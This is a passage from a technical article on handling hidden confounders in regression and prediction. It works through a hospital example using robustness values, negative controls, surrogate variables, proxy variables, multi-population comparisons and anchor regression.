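Cinelli and Hazlett condense the analysis into a robustness value, the strength at which a confounder with equal R²_Y and R²_X would reduce the estimated effect to zero. It needs only the coefficient's t-value and the regression's degrees of freedom:

RV = ½[√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²], where f = t/√(degrees of freedom)

With 100 patients, the severity coefficient of 0.634 has a t-value of about 11.5, so f is about 1.15 and the robustness value is 0.67. With 10,000 patients, the t-value is about 115, but f, the robustness value, and the bias stay the same.

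A confounder that explains less than 67% of the leftover variance in both severity and breathlessness cannot account for the whole estimate. A confounder that explains more than 67% in one and less in the other might, and *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) stresses this trade-off. A confounder that explained all the leftover variance in breathlessness would need to explain 57% of the leftover variance in severity to account for the whole estimate.

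The trait, at 39% and 28%, is well short of this. The hospital would be right to conclude that the disease makes people breathless, but its estimate of 0.634 would still be more than 50% above the true 0.4. By the same calculation, a confounder with equal shares of 43% would halve the estimate, and one with equal shares of 34% would reduce it to 0.4. These figures are more relevant than the 67% to a hospital that uses the coefficient to build features.

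A low robustness value does not mean that the effect is small, because the statistic measures only how easily a confounder could explain away an estimate. A confounder can also hide an effect. If the trait dulls breathlessness (k = −0.5), the estimate is 0.009 and the robustness value is about 1%, although the true effect is still 0.4.

### Comparing the hidden confounder with age

Whether a confounder of a given strength is plausible depends on knowledge from outside the data. Analysts often use a measured confounder as a benchmark and ask how an equally strong hidden one would change the estimate. The obvious way is to put the shares of variance that the measured confounder explains into the bias formula. Age explains 36% of the variance in severity, and 30% of the variance in breathlessness among equally sick patients. These figures give a bias of 0.226, so the hospital would report that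 a confounder as strong as age would still leave an effect of 0.41.

This is badly wrong. Cinelli and Hazlett derive bounds that account for the adjustment the regression has already made. Under those bounds, a confounder as strong as age could explain 56% of the remaining variance in severity and all of the remaining variance in breathlessness, which would reduce the effect to 0.009.

The shortcut fails even for an analyst who knows exactly how the trait compares with age. The trait explains 69% as much of the variance in severity as age does, and 9% as much of the variance in breathlessness among equally sick patients. Multiplying age's shares of variance by these ratios gives 25% and 2.7% for the trait, and a bias of 0.052. With the same ratios, the formal bounds give 39% and 28%, and the correct bias of 0.234.

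Part of the gap arises because the trait explains 25% of all the variance in severity, whereas the formula uses the trait's share of the variance that age leaves unexplained. The rest arises because severity is a collider. Among equally sick patients, carriers of the trait tend to be younger, and being younger makes them less breathless, which masks most of the trait's effect.

Cinelli and Hazlett show the same failure in a simulation where the treatment has no effect and the hidden confounder is exactly like the measured one. The regression estimates an effect of 0.5. Under the informal benchmark, a confounder like the measured one would reduce the estimate only to 0.31, while the formal bound correctly allows for an effect of zero. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett repeat the warning against the informal benchmark in their tutorial for *sensemakr*, software that computes the formal bounds.

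Even a valid bound depends on how the analyst defines "as strong as". *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that there are many definitions, and each leads to a different robustness check. Economists often use Oster's, which they interpret as comparing how strongly hidden and measured variables are related to the treatment. By that measure the trait is 1.39 times as strong as age, though it has a weaker effect than age on both severity and breathlessness. The measure also depends on the effects on the outcome, so a smaller k makes the trait look stronger.

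*How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that the literature gives no inherent reason to expect the bias from observed variables to be informative about the bias from unobserved ones. Comparing a hidden confounder with a measured variable therefore needs a specific argument. Cinelli and Hazlett give one in their main example, which studies whether being injured in attacks on villages in Darfur made people more favourable to peace. The estimated effect has a robustness value of 13.9%. They argue that attackers could tell little about individual villagers except their gender and singled out women for sexual violence, so a hidden confounder is unlikely to have influenced who was injured more than gender did. A confounder as strong as gender would leave 77% of the estimated effect, and one three times as strong would leave 32%.

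The hospital can't make a comparable argument for age, since a gene could easily matter more to a lung disease than age does. Cinelli and Hazlett also warn that researchers could make a result look safer by choosing a weak benchmark, such as a variable that barely affects severity. They decline to set a threshold for a good robustness value. They think 15% may be reassuring when researchers know how the treatment came about, but means little in a poorly controlled study where researchers don't know this.

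## Extra data and assumptions that remove the hidden bias

A sensitivity analysis can bound the hidden trait's influence, but it leaves the estimated effect at 0.634. Correcting the estimate takes information about the trait that one breathlessness score does not contain. The hospital might get it from a mediator that the trait does not affect, as in the front-door criterion, from other symptoms that the trait does affect, from rough measurements of the trait, or from records of populations where the trait relates differently to severity. Some of these sources let the hospital estimate the effect b, while others give only a clean predictor, meaning a score that no longer contains the trait.

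### Cancelling the trait with a second symptom

Suppose the hospital also records fatigue (X₂), which the trait affects twice as strongly as it affects breathlessness (X₁):

X₁ = 0.4Y + 0.5C + 0.3H + U₁

X₂ = 0.2Y + 0.6H + U₂

The errors are unrelated, with variances 0.14 and 0.48. The trait then cancels from one combination of the two scores:

2X₁ − X₂ = 0.6Y + C + (2U₁ − U₂)

Age is the only confounder left in it, and the hospital can subtract age as before.

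The cancellation also appears in the fitted effects. Regressing each symptom on severity and age gives b + 0.78k, which is 0.634 for breathlessness and 0.669 for fatigue. The factor 0.78 is the same for every symptom, so twice the breathlessness estimate minus the fatigue estimate is 0.6, the correct value. The error in the age coefficient is also proportional to k, so it cancels in the same way.

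The combination is noisy because it adds up the errors of both symptoms. The table compares it with a model that uses the same symptoms after adjusting only for age. The ten-feature columns assume five symptoms like breathlessness and five like fatigue, all with independent errors.

| Population | Two features, age adjusted | Two features, trait also cancelled | Ten features, age adjusted | Ten features, trait also cancelled |
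| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as training | 0.311 | 0.743 | 0.166 | 0.366 |
| Trait–severity correlation reversed | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.469 | 0.366 |
| Age–severity correlation reversed | 0.559 | 0.743 | 0.337 | 0.366 |
| Both reversed | 1.002 | 0.743 | 0.640 | 0.366 |

With two features, the clean predictor is stable but poor, and it is clearly better only when both correlations reverse. With ten features, it is a reasonable choice for a hospital that is concerned about a change in the trait's link to severity. Adding features would not help if the disease affected the symptoms in the same proportions as the trait does, because any combination that cancelled the trait would also cancel the disease.

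### Learning the proportions from the residuals

The hospital does not know that the trait affects fatigue twice as strongly, but it can learn this from the residuals. Regressing each symptom on severity and age leaves a residual equal to k times the part of the trait that severity and age do not predict, plus the symptom's own error. If the errors are independent, the covariance of two symptoms' residuals is 0.61 times the product of their k values.

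Two symptoms give only one covariance, which cannot determine a ratio. Suppose the hospital adds a third symptom, poor sleep, with k = 0.5. Its residual has a covariance of 0.091 with the breathlessness residual and 0.183 with the fatigue residual, so the ratio between those two must be 1 to 2.

Geneticists face the same problem with thousands of features. When they compare gene expression (how active each gene is) between groups of patients, hidden factors such as the laboratory or the processing date can distort the comparison. *Correcting gene expression data when neither the unwanted variation nor the factor of interest are observed* gives the example of a study that enrolls patients with a better prognosis towards the end. A model trained to predict prognosis may then instead predict when each sample was collected.

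*Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2015) puts several such methods into one framework. In its model, the fitted effect of a disease on each gene is the true effect plus a bias. The bias is the gene's sensitivity to each hidden factor, multiplied by a number that is the same for all genes and summed over the factors. Factor analysis estimates the sensitivities by explaining the covariances among the residuals with a few hidden variables. This requires at least 2r + 1 features for r hidden factors, so one hidden trait requires at least three symptoms.

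The best-known method of this kind is surrogate variable analysis (SVA), which decomposes the residuals into a few "surrogate variables" that stand in for the hidden factors. According to *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect*, researchers can use SVA without knowing which batch each sample came from, but it can remove unknown biological differences that matter.

An early version of SVA looked for hidden factors in the genes least correlated with the disease, assuming that the disease does not affect them. Wang and colleagues object that confounding can mask a real effect. This happens to breathlessness when k = −0.5, where the fitted effect is 0.009 but the true effect is 0.4.

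### From the clean predictor to the effect

Knowing the 1-to-2 ratio does not determine b. True effects of 0.4 on breathlessness and 0.2 on fatigue fit the data, but so do 0.3 and 0, or 0.634 and 0.669. Each pair gives 0.6 for the combination 2X₁ − X₂, and the records cannot show which pair is correct. More symptoms would not help, because each one adds another unknown effect along with its fitted coefficient. Wang and colleagues give two conditions that determine b.

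One option is to use negative controls, which are features that the disease cannot affect. The school lung-function test from the previous section is an example, so its fitted effect of 0.234 comes entirely from the trait. The residuals show that the trait affects breathlessness as strongly as it affects the test, and affects fatigue twice as strongly. Subtracting the trait's contribution gives true effects of 0.634 − 0.234 = 0.40 for breathlessness and 0.669 − 2 × 0.234 = 0.20 for fatigue.

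The other condition is sparsity, which roughly means that the disease affects fewer than half of the features. In a plot of the fitted effects against the sensitivities, most points then lie on a line whose slope is the common factor, and the features that the disease affects are outliers. Sparsity is plausible when the features are thousands of genes, but much less so when they are a list of symptoms, which doctors record because the disease affects them.

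In simulations with 5,000 genes, about 5% of them affected by the disease, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary regression and a later version of SVA produced far too many false positives, while their own methods mostly kept the rate near its target. With only 30 negative controls, they had to allow for error in estimating the hidden factors. RUV-4, a widely used earlier method that didn't do this, also produced too many false positives.

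They then applied the sparsity version to 143 patients with moderate or severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Removing 33 hidden factors reduced the standard deviation of the test statistics from 2.65 to 1.33, closer to the value of about 1 expected if few genes differ. But 579 of the 54,675 measurements then had p-values below 0.01, only slightly more than the roughly 547 expected by chance alone.

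Two datasets comparing men with women offer a better check, because the genes that differ should mostly be on the sex chromosomes or related to them. Among the 100 most significant genes, the number on those chromosomes rose from 11 to 27 in one dataset and from 20 to 31 in the other.

Some methods avoid the ambiguity through how they define the hidden component. *SOLVE* (She and Alterovitz, 2026), for example, requires it to be uncorrelated with the measured predictors. For ordinary regression, its coefficients for the predictors are then exactly the least-squares ones. The hospital would get 0.634 again, so the method separates hidden variation from the estimated effect without removing any confounding.

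If the variables are not normally distributed, the hospital may not need negative controls or sparsity. *The Promises of Parallel Outcomes* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2020) studies one cause with several effects that are independent given the cause and the hidden confounder. With yes-or-no variables and two effects, the data supply 7 numbers, but the model has 11 unknowns. With three effects, both counts are 15, and the researchers prove that the causal effects are identifiable under two further conditions.

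Within each severity level, their proof uses the joint distribution of the three symptoms to split patients into two groups, those with the trait and those without, but without identifying which is which. The hospital can match the groups across levels if the trait shifts at least one symptom in the same direction at every severity. For each severity, it then averages the symptom over the two groups, weighted by their overall proportions, to get the causal effect. This argument fails in the linear model with three effects and normal variables, so Zhou and colleagues also rely on sparsity there.

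### When symptoms are related for other reasons

All of this assumes that only the trait links the residuals. Suppose breathlessness also causes poor sleep, so that half of the error in breathlessness carries over into poor sleep. The covariance between the two residuals then rises from 0.091 to 0.161. The hospital would infer a ratio of 0.88 to 1 instead of 0.5 to 1 and form X₁ − 0.88X₂. Apart from age and noise, this equals 0.22Y − 0.23H, so the supposedly clean score contains about as much of the trait as of the disease.

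Chaibub Neto's method allows symptoms to affect one another, but this correction does not. With three symptoms, the hospital cannot detect such effects, because three values of k can always be found to fit the three covariances. With four symptoms, there are six covariances and four unknowns, so the hospital can test the fit. Wang and colleagues assume independent errors and point to factor models that allow weak correlations.

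An unrecorded mediator causes a different error. If the hospital had no fitness readings, differences in fitness among equally ill patients would also create shared variation in the residuals. The hospital might mistake this variation for the effect of a confounder and remove it, along with the part of the disease's effect that passes through fitness.

### Cleaning one patient at a time

Applying a fixed combination such as 2X₁ − X₂ to a new patient requires only X₁, X₂ and the patient's age. Methods that subtract an estimate of the hidden factor must also estimate it for each new patient, whose severity and batch are both unknown. To do this, Parker, Corrada Bravo and Leek (2014), in *Removing batch effects for prediction problems with frozen surrogate variable analysis*, store the estimated effect of the hidden factors on each gene in the training data, along with weights that favour genes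 affected by those factors but not by the disease. They then add the new sample to the training data, repeat the weighted decomposition to estimate the sample's hidden factors, and subtract the factors' effects.

In simulations, this improved accuracy when batch and outcome were related in the training data, but the benefit dropped off once their correlation exceeded 0.85. It significantly improved accuracy in five of nine real gene-expression studies, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the results in the other four were inconclusive. Parker and colleagues split each study at random into training and new samples, so this experiment shows that the method removes noise but doesn't test whether it protects against shift.

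*Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment* notes that the method requires new data to have the same sources of variation as the training data. The effects of a scanner fault that appeared after training would stay in the features. *CanID*, a classifier for childhood cancers, uses the method to make each new sample comparable to its training set.

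### Rough measurements of the trait

The hospital may be able to measure the trait imprecisely. Suppose it has a family-history score, P₁, and a blood marker, P₂, each equal to 0.8H plus an independent error with variance 0.36. Neither depends on age or the disease.

Treating P₁ as one more measured confounder reduces the estimated effect of severity from 0.634 to 0.513, which removes only about half of the bias. Adding P₂ as well lowers the estimate to 0.474. Measurement error prevents the regression from removing the rest.

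The two measurements work better if the hospital uses one to correct the error in the other. Among patients with the same severity and age, the blood marker is related to breathlessness only through the trait, and to the family-history score only through the trait:

Cov(X, P₂) / Cov(P₁, P₂) = 0.146/0.390 = 0.375

This is k/0.8, the amount of breathlessness that goes with each unit of P₁ if one ignores the error in P₁. The hospital can now subtract it:

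X − 0.375P₁ = 0.4Y + 0.5C + (error in X − 0.375 × error in P₁)

The trait is gone, so regressing this on severity and age gives the correct 0.4 and 0.5. Economists call P₂ an instrument for P₁ and usually do the calculation by two-stage least squares. They first predict P₁ from severity, age and P₂, then regress breathlessness on severity, age and the prediction. A single proxy would be enough if the hospital knew the proxy's error variance, for example from repeated measurements.

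The same subtraction gives a clean predictor for new patients, X − 0.5C − 0.375P₁. Its error is 0.544 in every population in the table, compared with 0.467 for the ideal score. The difference comes from the noise in P₁. Using the average of P₁ and P₂ instead would lower the error to 0.508.

An ordinary symptom can replace P₂. Fatigue depends on the disease, but this is not a problem because the calculation compares patients with equal severity. The hospital could use the school lung-function test as P₁ and fatigue as P₂, and recover b from the same three covariances as in the negative-control calculation. Zhou and colleagues use a version of this two-stage method for several confounders. The earlier example based on the method of Barber and colleagues also used such a noisy measurement.

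The assumptions are easy to violate. If the errors in P₁ and P₂ had a covariance of 0.1, perhaps because both came from the same interview, the estimated effect would be 0.448. If the disease raised P₁ with a coefficient of 0.2, the estimate would be wrong, at 0.325, but the score for new patients would still be free of the trait.

### Proximal inference

Proximal causal inference extends this idea to nonlinear relationships. Bai and colleagues describe its two kinds of proxy. The first may influence the exposure but is related to the outcome only through the exposure and the confounders. The second may influence the outcome, but the exposure does not affect it. In the hospital, a genetic screening result that affects how early patients receive treatment could be the first kind of proxy, and the school lung-function test could be the second.

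The analyst looks for a bridge function of severity, age and the outcome-side proxy. In every group of patients with the same severity, age and exposure-side proxy, the function's average must equal the average breathlessness. In the linear example, the bridge function is 0.4Y + 0.5C + 0.375P₁. Averaging it over the population's values of P₁ and age, with severity held fixed, gives the causal effect of severity.

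This requires completeness: the exposure-side proxy must vary with everything about the confounder that matters. For example, a test with only two results would fail for a trait with three genetic variants, because two averages cannot determine three unknowns. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025) note in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* that such equations can be nearly unsolvable even when the effect is formally identifiable, which makes estimates unstable.

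### Proxies when the population changes

Other researchers use proxies to adapt predictions to a new population instead of estimating an effect. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) describes a method by Alabdulmohsin and others. They assume latent shift, meaning that the populations differ only in how common each value of the hidden confounder is. Their training data include a noisy measurement of the confounder and a variable through which the features affect the response. From these data, they identify the best predictor for a population in which they observe only the features.

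A simpler case shows why proxies help. Suppose a blood test is positive for 90% of people with the trait and 10% of people without it. If 26% of tests are positive in the training population and 58% in a new region, then 20% of the training population and 60% of the new region must have the trait. The hospital can use these shares to reweight its model for the new region. The reweighted model still uses the trait's association with severity, updated for that region, so it predicts well there but does not estimate b.

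Latent shift does not cover the reversed correlation in the table, because it requires severity and breathlessness to have the same joint distribution at each value of the trait. Early treatment changes how ill carriers become, which violates this requirement. Counting carriers in the new region would not show that they are now healthier than other people.

*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) addresses proxies that violate completeness. For example, a test used as a proxy cannot distinguish two genetic variants that produce the same distribution of test results. The method groups such variants together and treats each population as a mixture of these groups. If the training populations satisfy a rank condition, the method identifies a single robust predictor. It had lower error than earlier methods on synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

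### Comparing coefficients across populations

Records from several populations can replace proxies if the trait's link to severity differs among them. Suppose the hospital obtains labelled records from the region that screens for the trait. The effects of severity, age and the trait on each symptom are the same there, but the trait–severity correlation is −0.5. The fitted effects of severity are:

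| Feature | Training population | Screening region | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breathlessness | 0.634 | 0.166 | 0.469 |
| Fatigue | 0.669 | −0.269 | 0.938 |
| 2 × breathlessness − fatigue | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |

The true effects cancel in the differences, so the differences are proportional to k. They give the 1-to-2 ratio with only two symptoms, even if the errors in the symptoms are correlated. This yields a predictor free of the hidden bias but not b, because the differences show only how much the bias changed, not how large it was in either place.

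Even with one symptom, we can recover b if we also assume that the trait and the error in breathlessness each have the same variance in both populations. The residual variance of breathlessness is then a constant minus 0.64B², where B is the bias in a population, because severity accounts for more of the trait where the two are more closely related. Suppose the second population is a clinic where the trait–severity correlation is 0.2. The fitted effects in the first and second populations are 0.634 and 0.494, and the residual variances are 0.195 and 0.224, respectively. The biases differ by 0.14, and their sum is the difference between the residual variances divided by 0.64 × 0.14, or about 0.33. The biases are therefore 0.23 and 0.09, and b is 0.40.

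This calculation is fragile. If the error variance of the second clinic's questionnaire were just 0.03 higher, the result would be b = 0.23.

Coefficients can also differ for other reasons. If the clinics measured breathlessness on different scales, only its coefficient would change. The hospital would wrongly conclude that the trait affected only breathlessness, so it would discard that score and keep fatigue, which the trait affects more.

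*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) analyses a related limit for tasks where features cause the response. Even when features differ a lot between populations, some spurious combination of them may hardly vary, and then it cannot be detected from the data. In the hospital example, each extra population adds one set of differences, so two hidden traits require at least three populations. If one trait has the same link to severity everywhere, its influence stays in the score.

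### Differences in averages and anchor regression

Average severity may also differ between regions. Suppose air pollution makes patients in one region one standard deviation sicker on average, without changing the trait or affecting breathing in any other way. Average breathlessness is then 0.4 higher, and dividing the difference in breathlessness by the difference in severity gives b. The region acts as an instrument for severity. If patients in the region instead have more of the trait, by two standard deviations on average, severity and breathlessness both rise by 1 and the ratio is 1.0, so the hospital has to know why the averages differ before it can use the ratio to estimate b.

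Knowing the true effect b for one symptom does not let the hospital remove the hidden trait's influence from that symptom, because the trait is unmeasured. If the hospital knew b for two symptoms, it could remove that influence, because the gaps between the fitted and true effects are proportional to k.

García Meixide and Ríos Insua use differences in averages between environments for tasks where the feature causes the response. Their model predicts the response from βX + K(X − μ), where μ is the feature's average in the given environment. β is the causal effect, and the K term represents the hidden confounder, which they assume is related to a person's deviation from the average in the same way in every environment. To predict in a new environment, they need only unlabelled features to estimate the new μ.

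With several features, the averages from different environments must point in enough different directions to separate β from K. With one feature and one environment, the estimate of β is the average response divided by the average feature, which is correct only if the true line passes through the origin. When the averages carry too little information, the Bayesian version still gives estimates, but they move towards the prior, so an analyst should check how much of the answer comes from the data. In simulations, the Bayesian version's prediction intervals contained the truth about as often as they should. Intervals from ordinary least squares were at best comparable to the new method's worst case.

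Anchor regression, which as noted earlier penalises errors that vary with a recorded outside variable, does not try to estimate the causal effect. If R is the prediction error and R_A is the part of it that a linear regression on the outside variable (the anchor, here the region) can predict, the method minimises

E[(R − R_A)²] + γE[R_A²]

With γ = 1, anchor regression is ordinary least squares. A larger γ protects against larger shifts of the kind the anchor produced in training.

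In the example where the trait is more common in one region, a very large γ gives the raw breathlessness score a slope of 1.0, because average severity and average breathlessness rise by the same amount. The error then stays at 0.300 however common the trait becomes. The unadjusted model from the earlier comparison has a lower error in its own region, but its error rises to 0.368 when average severity differs by two standard deviations. The anchor model is stable because it uses the trait's association with severity, so its slope gives no information about b.

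Anchor regression cannot help with the screening region, where only the correlation between trait and severity differs. The averages are the same in both populations, so the penalty is zero for every slope and the method reduces to least squares on the pooled data.

Reddy and colleagues use differences between environments more informally. They simulated data with a hidden confounder whose average differs between environments, and gave a regression the feature's average, spread and quantiles in each environment as extra inputs. These summaries serve as proxies for the confounder, and with them the regression learned the correct direction of the feature's effect.

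### Invariant representations for anticausal tasks

Images have no obvious coefficients to compare, so researchers train networks to find invariant features. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) uses two stages. One network learns features that record how both the label and the environment influence the image. A second compresses them into features that should be independent of the environment among cases with the same label. To enforce this, training penalizes differences between the environments' average features at each label.

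If the trait's link to severity varies across the training environments, the hospital's clean combination satisfies this condition and the raw breathlessness score does not. If the link is the same in all of them, the raw score can also satisfy the condition, so the method won't necessarily remove the trait.

Behnam and Wang report 84.4% accuracy on Camelyon17, a collection of medical images from several hospitals, against 65.5% for the best competing method. This large gain is weak evidence that their method handles hidden confounding. Their opening diagram includes confounders such as age and sex that affect both disease and image, but in their formal problem only the label and the environment affect the image. Differences in how hospitals prepare and scan samples fit that formal problem without any hidden common cause.

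### How much data from the new population is enough

Unlabelled records can help in anticausal tasks, and *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) applies this to shifted populations. A change in how the response produces the features alters the features' distribution, which the hospital can see without labels. In the screening region, for example, the variance of raw breathlessness falls from 1 to 0.76. A less varied mix of patients could also cause this, so the hospital would know that something had changed but not necessarily what.

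Labelled records can determine which model to use. By the result of Kostin and colleagues described earlier, the number needed is roughly log(number of candidates) divided by the gap between the models' errors. That number is enough only with a procedure that combines the candidates and narrows the choice in stages. Ordinary validation, which picks the model with the lowest error on the labelled records, may need roughly log(number of candidates) divided by the square of the gap.

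In the screening region, the ten-feature models differ in error by 0.10. Ignoring constants, which may be large, the careful procedure needs about 7 labelled patients to choose between them, and ordinary validation needs about 65. The two-feature models differ by only 0.01, so the two methods need about 70 and 7,000 patients respectively. With a gap that small, choosing the wrong model makes little difference to the hospital.
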